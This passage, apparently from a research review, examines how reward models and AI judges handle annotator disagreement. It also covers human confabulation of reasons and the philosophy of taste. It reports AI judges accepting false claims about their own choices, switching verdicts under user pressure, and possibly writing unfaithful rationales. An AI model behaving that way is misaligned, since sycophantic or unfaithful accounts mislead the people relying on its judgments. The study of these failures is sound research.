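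Their main example is about how much people care. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes, and the information is worth −1 to each of them and +10 to each of the others. Its average value is +1.2, so including it would maximize average benefit, but 80% of the votes go against it.

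No training method that uses only comparisons can reliably fix this. If the information were worth +2 to low-income students instead of +10, the average value would be −0.4 and the right decision would change, but every vote would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which option has the higher average value.

They don't conclude that average value is always the better goal, since favoring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the Bradley-Terry ranking usually matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. This assumption is reasonable when the noise comes from careless clicks, but not in the Pell Grant example.

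Their proposed remedy is to predict a range of rewards for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, and assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range of rewards is a sign that something hidden affects people's opinion of the response.

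The researchers tested the idea on a dataset in which half the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half concerned harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They measured the share of variation in the predicted rewards that came from the responses rather than from hidden context. That share was 89% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% for one trained on both.

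They also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Another version of their method assigned probabilities to a fixed set of reward values and penalized responses with uncertain rewards. It scored the harmful response higher 13% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, down from 68%.

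Wins and losses alone reveal little about the size of σ for a given pair. A gap of 0.25 between the means with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a 60% chance of winning, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. Comparisons with other responses help narrow this down, but asking annotators how strongly they prefer one response is more direct.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

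Zhang and colleagues use the strength of each preference in their own version of the mean-variance reward model. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads a prompt and one response and predicts the mean and variance of the rewards that annotators would give. It does the same for the other response.
2. The difference between the two rewards then has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ allows for annotators judging similar responses alike. During training, it is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant that the researchers tuned.
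3. Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into verdicts. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything higher is a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to B on the negative side. The area under the normal curve in each range is the predicted share of annotators.
4. Training minimizes the KL divergence between these predicted shares and the actual ones.

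For the necklace pair, suppose the short response's mean reward is half a point higher and ρ is zero. The table shows the model's predictions if the rewards for each response had a standard deviation of 0.3 or 1.5.

| Predicted verdict | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short response significantly better | 1% | 32% |
| Short response slightly better | 49% | 18% |
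| Tie | 49% | 18% |
| Long response slightly better | 1% | 15% |
| Long response significantly better | 0% | 17% |

The means are the same in both columns. With the small deviation, people mildly prefer the short response or don't care. With the large deviation, about half have a strong preference, but they disagree about which response is better. A single reward per response can't represent this difference.

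To find diverging pairs, the researchers subtract a multiple of the two standard deviations from the distance between the two means. A low result suggests that people disagree. For conventional reward models, the researchers treat a small reward gap as the sign of disagreement.

They trained the models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Accuracy is how often the model's preferred response matches an annotator's choice. Detection is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen pair with significantly diverging preferences as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without them. Guessing would score 0.5 on detection.

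| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, Zhang and colleagues | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
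| Score classifier, Zhang and colleagues | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new mean-variance model matched the accuracy of the best Bradley-Terry model and was better at finding disagreement. The score classifier, which predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5, was even better at finding disagreement but slightly less accurate.

More surprisingly, Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every vote. In theory, split votes should produce small reward gaps, but a small gap can also mean that everyone finds the responses equally good. This ambiguity probably explains part of the failure.

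Detection scores of 0.58 to 0.65 are still modest, so a developer who used these models to filter out contested pairs would lose many uncontested pairs and keep many contested ones. The mean-variance model also can't distinguish a strong opinion from a strong but random click because, like the other models, it learns from one vote per person.

### AI judges name a winner either way

Judges that write out a verdict have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the Arena-Hard benchmark's judging prompt, which allows ties, and counted how often it named a winner.

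| Human votes on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| High agreement on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significantly diverging preferences | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about diverging pairs as about pairs with an agreed winner. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive about diverging pairs overall, but no less decisive about those with strong preferences on both sides. Naming a winner for a 60/40 pair is reasonable because one response is more popular, but a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the annotators agreed or diverged.

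Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a tie when annotators disagree about a pair. This would stop it from always siding with one group, but a tie could then mean either that nobody has a preference or that people have strong and opposite ones. Predicting the distribution of verdicts distinguishes these two cases.

The judge's choices on diverging pairs also followed clear patterns. When one response complied with a risky request and the other refused, the judge picked compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. When both responses refused, it favored those that offered a solution or suggested professional help, while responses that simply said they couldn't help lost 71% of the time. In a separate test with ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several interpretations scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, and those that asked the user to clarify scored 6.9.

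These preferences can affect a chatbot's ranking on a benchmark. WildBench takes its prompts from real conversations and uses a language model to score the responses. The researchers ran their score classifier on responses from five leading chatbots and looked for prompts whose responses were likely to receive both the lowest and the highest score. They then read the 50 most divisive prompts.

For 21 of the 50 prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified, and a chatbot asked for clarification on six of them and lost five times. A developer would lose points for building a chatbot that refuses whenever some users would want it to, or that asks for clarification before guessing, even though many people support such a policy.

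Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would be fairer to some chatbots, but the benchmarks would then not measure how chatbots handle contested requests. The researchers read only the prompts their classifier ranked highest, so their check doesn't show how many divisive prompts it missed.

### Judges trained to match human distributions

Developers can keep contested pairs and train a judge to predict how annotators split on them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, read the judge's distribution from the probabilities it assigns to the possible verdict words. Most of the weight in their loss goes to the KL divergence between this distribution and the share of annotators who chose each verdict. A smaller weight, about 20% in the best setting, goes to predicting the majority label, which keeps training stable.

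An additional training step is meant to keep the judge from fitting chance variation in the votes when there are few annotators. Before each update, a program searches the distributions close to the recorded one for the one that the judge currently predicts worst, and the judge trains on that instead.

One of the four test datasets, MT-Bench, consists of human preferences between chatbot responses. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a KL divergence of 3.36 from the human votes. Training on majority labels reduced this to 0.83, and the full method reduced it to 0.68. The full method was also no less accurate at predicting the majority label, scoring 63.6% compared with 63.0% after majority training.

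The detailed results are less encouraging for preference data. Without the worst-case search, distribution training on MT-Bench scored 0.831, almost the same as majority training at 0.833. On MNLI, a language inference dataset with five annotators per item, distribution training produced most of the gain even without the search. MT-Bench guarantees only one human vote per pair, and with a single vote the label distribution and the majority label are identical. The gain on MT-Bench may therefore come from the judge being less confident about every pair, rather than from it identifying the pairs people disagree on.

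In October 2026, Lyu and colleagues tried leaving the judge unchanged and training a small add-on that adjusts its internal activations at one layer. For ordered ratings, they train the add-on on individual votes, using a version of squared error that penalizes near misses less than distant ones. On 14 benchmarks, the average distance from the human distribution fell from 0.565 to 0.352, on a scale from 0 to about 0.83. Their reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method reached 0.338 but trained 88 times as many parameters.

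Matching the distribution also raised the correlation between the judge's expected score and the mean human score from 0.449 to 0.579, although the add-on was never trained on mean scores. A developer who cares only about the average may therefore still have a reason to keep the separate votes.

After training, the judge was furthest from the human votes on code preferences from HelpSteer3, where the distance fell only from 0.641 to 0.546. When Lyu and colleagues gave the adjustment access to each item's human ratings, the average distance fell to 0.179. This suggests that a small model can output roughly the right distribution, but that predicting the distribution for an unseen item is harder. The add-ons also transferred poorly between benchmarks, so each new criterion would need its own human votes.

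### Can models stand in for a spread of people?

A distribution would be much cheaper to get without human votes, for example by asking one model the same question many times. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,000 Reddit comments and 28 emotion labels, collecting 40 answers per comment from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

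The spread of the models' answers correlated only weakly with the spread of human labels, at between 0.20 and 0.24. A much smaller model trained on human labels for the same task reached 0.47. Increasing the randomness of the answers brought the models' distributions somewhat closer to the human ones, but it didn't make GPT-5.4-mini better at identifying which comments people disagreed about.

A panel of different models seems more promising, because different companies built them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on ChaosNLI items and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of the 100 human labels. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of c, their number of effective votes is

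k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

On one set of items the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges, however many, would raise that only to about 2.6. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two chatbot responses, the nine were worth 2.0 votes. By the same measure, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' answers barely helped.

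Kohli's measure treats every minority answer as an error, so it is a poor fit for questions on which people reasonably differ. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, instead use squared error to compare a panel's vote shares with the human label distribution. As derived above, if the true share is p, one random human vote has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), and the average of m votes has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/m. The researchers use this to calculate how many random human votes, averaged together, would produce the same error as the panel.

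Together, 32 models captured the split in human verdicts as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 votes from randomly chosen people would on three language inference tasks, and as well as 1.5 votes on a test of whether online comments are toxic. Adding more models of the same kind would raise the first three figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Four randomly chosen people would therefore show the split at least as well as any number of these models.

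Evidence on current models and real preferences is thinner. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, had a panel of eight judges choose either response or a tie. On two held-out tests, the panel's majority verdict matched the human label 47.9% and 50.4% of the time. The best single judge scored 48.1% on the first test (Gemini-3.1-Pro) and 50.3% on the second (GPT-5.4). A small model trained on human preferences scored 50.5% and 55.8%. These figures measure agreement with single labels, not distributions, but they are no evidence that a bigger panel makes up for missing human data.

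These panels all count single-label answers, but a developer could instead ask one model to estimate how people would vote. In August 2026, Lail asked OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra to predict the human distribution for 3,113 ChaosNLI items. On average, the predictions put roughly a quarter of the probability on the wrong labels, an error about three times the difference between two random halves of the 100 annotators. Even so, each prediction carried about as much weight as five human labels in Lail's statistical model. That measure isn't directly comparable with the panel figures, but it suggests that one model's estimate of the split may be at least as useful as a count of many models' votes.

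The model's confidence didn't show when to trust it. Its confidence averaged above 90 out of 100 on ChaosNLI despite the errors. In another test, the model predicted rolls of loaded dice from a short description. With no information, it was about 91% confident. When it was told only that the die was loaded, its confidence fell to almost zero, although its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

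A prediction of 50/50 can therefore mean either that people are evenly split or that the judge has too little information to predict their votes. More human votes would reduce the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. Lail used this difference to decide which ChaosNLI items most needed extra labels, and removed 83% more error than choosing the items with the most uncertain predictions did. Choosing the items that had the fewest human labels worked about as well.

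## Causes, reported reasons and justifications

The share of annotators who preferred the short response to the necklace prompt doesn't show why they preferred it. Their written rationales might, but "rationale" can mean three things. It can mean the cause of a verdict, which is whatever actually led the annotator to it; the reported reason, which is what the annotator says led them to it; or a justification, which is a reason for somebody else to accept the verdict.

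### How each kind of rationale can be correct

Suppose Annotator 2 skimmed both necklace responses and picked the short one because it came last. Annotator 2 doesn't realize this, and honestly remembers rejecting the long response for recommending gold, although it only lists factors to consider. Here are three possible rationales for the vote:

| Rationale for picking the short response | Is it the cause? | Does Annotator 2 believe it was the reason? | Does it justify the verdict? |
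|---|---|---|---|
| It was the last one on the page | Yes | No | No |
| The long response just recommends gold | No | Yes | No |
| The prompt doesn't mention who the gift is for, so a brief answer that leaves the choice open is enough | No | No | Yes |

A claim about what caused a preference judgment is correct if the supposed cause made a difference to the judgment. Researchers could check whether presentation order had an effect by showing the same pair in both orders to many annotators and seeing whether the votes change.

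A reported reason is correct in a weaker sense if it is sincere, meaning the annotator believes it. It is faithful only if it also describes what produced the verdict. Annotator 2's memory about gold is sincere but unfaithful.

A justification is correct if its claims about the responses are true and support the verdict under the applicable standard. Whether a brief answer was enough, for example, does not depend on Annotator 2's state of mind. The HelpSteer guidelines set one standard, and a project that asks for personal taste sets another.

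An AI judge's reported reason is the rationale it writes. A generative reward model writes its rationale before its verdict, so the rationale can affect the verdict. It may still be unfaithful, because the model may favor one response from the start and write reasons to fit. A reward that depends only on the verdict doesn't test for this, but a researcher can, by reversing the order of the responses or editing the rationale and checking whether the verdict changes.

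### Causes that people do not notice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, report the best-known evidence that people miss the causes of their own choices. They asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

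Another of their experiments is closer to what annotators do. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their overall opinion of the teacher had influenced these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said the reverse, that these traits had made them like him less. In the same way, an annotator who dislikes long answers might sincerely report that the long necklace response is less clear.

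People also cite factors that had no effect on their judgments. In one test, students rated a film they had watched while a power saw ran outside the room. Of these students, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a judgment, they usually name a cause that seems plausible rather than observing the real one. On this account, a report will be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A difference of 300 words between two responses is both, so an annotator who says that length decided the necklace pair could well be right. An annotator who doesn't mention the order of the responses gives almost no evidence about whether order mattered.

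Response order may affect annotators' choices in real preference data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons and written justifications to NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second responses may have been better because stronger models wrote more of them, or annotators may have favored whichever response they read last.

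The stocking experiment has weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledged. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only one of several causes, in which case a shopper who named a different one was partly right. And the researchers chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

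A philosophical objection is that the experiment tests the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. Someone who compares the stockings and chooses a pair may be able to describe that comparison accurately without knowing that position influenced it. This is a fair defense of people's knowledge of their own deliberation. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know what produced a verdict, because a rationale that omits the deciding influence is incomplete even if every thought it describes occurred.

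### How giving reasons can change a preference

Asking for a reason can also alter the preference itself. In the first experiment in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students judged strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. They tasted five jams, then half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major (*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, The MIT Press Reader). The ratings of students who had written about their major correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who had written about the jams.

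Agreement with experts is a questionable test of taste, as Wilson later conceded. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) therefore asked whether people stayed happy with their choices. Students evaluated five posters, some of them writing down reasons, and each took one home. Of those who had not written reasons, 95% picked a painting by Monet or Van Gogh over a humorous poster, compared with 64% of those who had. About three weeks later, the students who had written reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the others.

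The proposed explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever is easy to put into words. It may be easier to say why a cat poster is funny than why a Monet is appealing. Preference annotators who know they must justify their choice could be affected similarly. An annotator might choose the long necklace response because an easy sentence to write about it, "It covers more factors", came to mind. The rationale would then be faithful, but the annotator would have voted differently if no explanation had been required.

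The jam study does not show that people were wrong about their reasons. The MIT Press Reader points out that the students' stated reasons closely matched their own ratings, so they knew the immediate basis for their judgments. Most of them tasted all five jams before explaining any of their opinions, so they may also have forgotten details by the time they wrote. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote about each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

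### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to get people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three rounds, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph that the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

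Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who voiced suspicion later raised the figure to no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness." According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect and that participants were not just afraid to speak up. The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) found that shoppers detected no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas they had just tasted or smelled.

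Many of the explanations were confabulations, false accounts given without intent to deceive. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman but was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one might say they preferred her for her dark hair. Other participants described the woman they had originally picked, and might say they liked her smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real choices and those of swapped ones.

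This similarity suggests that a rationale shouldn't be trusted just because it sounds confident. It doesn't show that ordinary explanations are false, since the experimenters created the falsehood by changing the outcome. Someone who accurately explains a real choice could still confabulate after a swap.

### Swapped responses in preference annotation

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to chatbot responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset released by Anthropic. After some choices, they saw a new page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and a request to justify the choice. For each person, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected.

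Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 182, or 91%, pass. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Wu then had language models compare each justification with both responses to find out which one it described:

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Reasons that fit only the original choice | 69 | Praise for extra detail about Columbus's plans |
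| Reasons that fit only the swapped response | 42 | Praise for its clear list of steps |
| Reasons too vague to trace | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

In one of the 42 clear confabulations, the prompt asked why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The participant chose a response that explained the connection with Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which calls Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". This reason doesn't explain the original choice, and it is also a poor justification for the response on the page.

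The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps participants failed to notice. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the wrong response was on the page, so criticizing the displayed response wasn't enough. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine who hadn't objected to any swap described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have noticed at the time and carried on.

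The page also hid the alternative response and the label of the participant's choice, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both responses visible. Many of the original preferences may have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and guessing would produce 50%. Some participants may have had no real preference (a "non-attitude"), and therefore no real reason to remember.

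The experiment is better evidence about written rationales than about preference labels, because the swaps happened after participants had voted and an ordinary platform would have kept the original vote. Wu, however, treats the results as evidence that the labels are unreliable.

Wu flipped some of the HH-RLHF labels and trained reward models on the result to estimate how much damage bad labels could do. Flipping 10% at random lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Flipping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps did far more harm than flipping those of the 30% with the largest.

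With half of the labels flipped, the data contained no usable preferences, but the reward model still tended to score longer responses higher. Such a model might prefer the long necklace response for its length, even though no annotator had taught it to. A generative reward model with the same bias could write a persuasive but unfaithful rationale about the quality of the advice.

### Telling AI judges that they chose the other response

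Wu ran a parallel test on fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. None of them is among the strongest models today. Each model compared up to 200 pairs and explained its choices. The experimenter then told the model it had made the opposite choice, with wording such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate. The model's first answer remained in the conversation.

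Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first picked Response B for moving the conversation towards practical steps and criticized Response A as repetitive. When Response A was then falsely presented as its choice, it wrote that Response A was focused and that Response B introduced a confusing tangent.

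Wu suspected that some models were only comparing the experimenter's words with the reasons they had already written. In a further test, the models therefore first gave only their choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest change: its acceptance of false attributions rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although its actual choice was still visible in the conversation. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six kept detecting nearly every false attribution.

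Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly named the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. A coding error had spoiled the condition for the other two. The result means that many of these judges would produce a rationale for whichever side a user seemed to favor. It isn't choice blindness, because a model that changed its answer under pressure may have kept track of its original choice.

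None of these tests directly measures whether the models' original rationales were faithful. A judge could choose the short necklace response because it came second, say it did so because the response was concise, and then reject any suggestion that it had chosen the long one. That judge would pass Wu's test even though its rationale was unfaithful. Reversing the order of the responses would be more revealing, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite earlier research that put position bias in judges based on GPT-4 and Claude at between 25% and 75%.

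### What annotators mention in their justifications

The HelpSteer2-Preference justifications show which reasons annotators consider worth giving. They average about 100 words, and nearly all discuss both responses. The researchers counted topics in one justification per pair, first by searching for common keywords and then by using a language model to check whether the text discussed each topic.

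| Topic | Found by keywords | Found by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Style, such as friendliness or humor | – | 5.9% |
| Agreement with the user's views or writing style | – | 1.4% |

The two methods give such different percentages that the exact figures deserve little weight. But with both methods, annotators mention helpfulness and correctness much more often than length.

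The annotators had just rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and their guidelines told them to penalize unnecessary length, so the 23.6% for verbosity is not an admission of bias. If Annotator 2 wrote that the long necklace response was padded, that would be a reason the guidelines approved. The rating form may also have suggested reasons that annotators would not have thought of themselves.

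Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take the rarity of comments about style as a sign that their instructions kept annotators focused on substance, but Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give reason to doubt this. A response's friendliness could make it seem more helpful, just as the teacher's warmth made his accent seem more attractive, and the annotator would then write about helpfulness. The counts also leave out many dissenters, because each justification came from an annotator whose preference score matched the final one for the pair. Annotator 1's reasons for choosing the long response would have been excluded if the short one had won.

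### Whether human rationales are still useful

Wu's results don't justify dismissing human rationales as a standard for a judge, even though people will explain choices they never made. Of the 182 justifications that accompanied undetected swaps, 69 still matched the original choice, compared with 42 that clearly matched the swapped response. The 69 don't prove that the rationales were faithful, because people can remember what they liked about a response without knowing what decided their vote. But they are hard to explain if people were inventing their reasons from whatever was on the page.

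Even a confabulated reason can be a sound justification. The participant who praised the clear list of steps hadn't chosen that response, so the comment was a false account of their choice. But the response did contain such a list, which could be a good reason for someone else to prefer it. Readers can check whether the justification is sound without knowing anything about the participant.

Rationales can also reveal something that other annotators missed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues say they dropped the most contested HelpSteer3-Preference pairs because large disagreement suggests that a task was too subjective or that annotators had overlooked something important. Written reasons could help distinguish these cases. If one annotator points out an invented fact, the others can check it, even if something else caused that annotator's vote.

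How much a confabulation matters therefore depends on the purpose of the rationale. Someone choosing between two answers mainly needs true and relevant reasons. A developer looking for hidden bias needs to know what caused the judgment, and an annotator's account is weak evidence of that unless an experiment supports it. Asking annotators to review their reasons later, as in the language inference study, shows whether they still accept those reasons. This is useful to anyone who wants to represent the annotators' views, but it doesn't show that the reasons caused the original labels.

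Training a judge model on human reasons doesn't necessarily improve its verdicts. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, a judge trained to write a human-style justification before its verdict scored 88.1% on the benchmark RewardBench, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%. The justifications may have made the verdict harder to learn, since most of their 100 or so words have little influence on which response wins. RewardBench scores only verdicts, so the result doesn't show whether the justifications were good.

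A sound reason also isn't enough to establish a verdict. Wu's participants saw only one response while writing, and most responses have some merit. Annotator 2 could truthfully praise the short necklace response for getting to the point or, after a swap, praise the long one for helping the buyer think the decision through. To justify choosing the short one, Annotator 2 would have to explain why brevity matters more here than detail, and Annotator 1 might still disagree.

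## Whether disagreement rules out a single correct rationale

Annotator 2 can truthfully say that the short necklace response gets to the point, and Annotator 1 can truthfully say that the long one gives the buyer more to go on. If both are careful people who prefer different answers, it is tempting to conclude that neither has a correct rationale, in the sense of a justification that other people should accept. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

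1. Informed and attentive annotators sometimes choose different responses.
2. In some of these cases, neither annotator is mistaken.
3. A correct rationale shows that its verdict is the right one.
4. If neither verdict is mistaken, no rationale can show that one of them is the right one.

Therefore, in those cases, neither verdict has a correct rationale.

If the argument were sound, a judge could write nothing correct about such a pair, and any reference rationale for it would be arbitrary. The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 4 holds as long as "the right one" implies that the other verdict is wrong. The other three premises are easier to doubt.

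### Whether one of the annotators is mistaken

Two annotators who imagine different people receiving the necklace are answering different questions, and each might accept the other's judgment for the recipient the other had in mind. If they each state in their rationale which recipient they assumed, both rationales can be correct.

In other cases, one annotator has missed something. Suppose the long response had claimed that gold tarnishes faster than silver. If Annotator 1 overlooked this error, the vote for the long response may be a mistake. The same can happen in disputes about beauty. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), describes a man who thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than another film star, Mai Zetterling, only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, a mistake that a photograph could correct.

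These explanations don't cover every split vote, since annotators in the language inference study still disagreed after rejecting their own errors. Anyone who thinks one side is always mistaken therefore needs a standard that applies even when both sides have read the task and the responses correctly.

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that there is a standard of taste. He first considered the opposing view that a feeling can't be false because it doesn't describe anything outside itself, so a thousand people can have a thousand different feelings about a poem and all be right. Hume replied that tastes seem equally good only when the works are close in quality, and that nobody believes this about very unequal works. Anyone who ranked the minor poet Ogilby level with Milton would, he thought, seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as a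 mountain.

Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's taste can be better than another's. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Both men had noticed something real that the others had missed, and they had given different but correct reasons for nearly the same verdict. So a verdict can have more than one correct rationale even when people agree on it.

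Hume thought the standard of taste was the joint verdict of good critics, who have good sense, sensitivity to detail, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. These critics can be hard to identify, but he thought who they are is a question of fact that people can investigate like any other.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) offers a rough test of whether trained readers converge. In the experiment, 28 readers from graduate creative-writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of short passages in the style of well-known authors. A human writer had written one passage in each pair and an AI model the other, and the readers didn't know which was which. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while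 the general readers leaned towards the AI's. Agreement on quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers.

Trained readers may have agreed partly because they disliked the clichés typical of AI writing at the time. But when the researchers further trained a model on each author's complete works, most of these clichés disappeared, and the trained readers' agreement rose to 0.67, with an overall preference now for the AI passages. Agreement among the general readers was still only 0.12.

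This gives Hume some support, though even 0.67 leaves plenty of disagreement among the experts. Their agreement may also come from similar schooling. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites the critic Mark McGurl's observation that the motto of American writing programs changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the decades after. Readers trained in different decades might have agreed on different verdicts.

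Hume didn't expect good critics to agree about everything. He allowed for differences of temperament, age and culture that are "entirely blameless on both sides". A reader might prefer the love poet Ovid at 20 and the historian Tacitus at 50. Another of his examples closely resembles the necklace pair. Some people like concise writing and others like it copious, and he thought no standard could decide between them. So although Hume defended a standard of taste, he would probably accept that neither Annotator 1 nor Annotator 2 is mistaken.

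### Whether two people can disagree and both be right

Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes that the claim is false, and neither has made a mistake. His main example is two people who know the work of Matisse and Picasso well and disagree about who was the better artist. Many people would say that both are entitled to their view, but there is a short proof that this is impossible. Applied to the necklace pair, it goes as follows:

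1. Annotator 2 believes that the short response is better, and Annotator 1 believes that it is not.
2. If the short response is better, Annotator 1 believes something untrue.
3. If it is not better, Annotator 2 believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.

At least one of them has therefore made a mistake. If the responses are equally good, Annotator 2 is mistaken, and so is Annotator 1 if they believe the long one is better.

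Realists accept this result. They think one side is wrong about Matisse even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this ignores an obvious difference between disputes. When two people disagree about how many chairs are in a room, they assume that someone has miscounted and check, which they don't do when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

A milder realist says that one person's belief is false but that the person did nothing wrong in forming it. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it is hard to see how people who have all the evidence and reason perfectly could still reach a false conclusion. Other philosophers have defended such views. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) proposes a version on which both people follow the rules for forming beliefs, although one belief is false. *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* (Schafer,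 2011) argues that faultless disagreement about matters of taste is compatible with realism.

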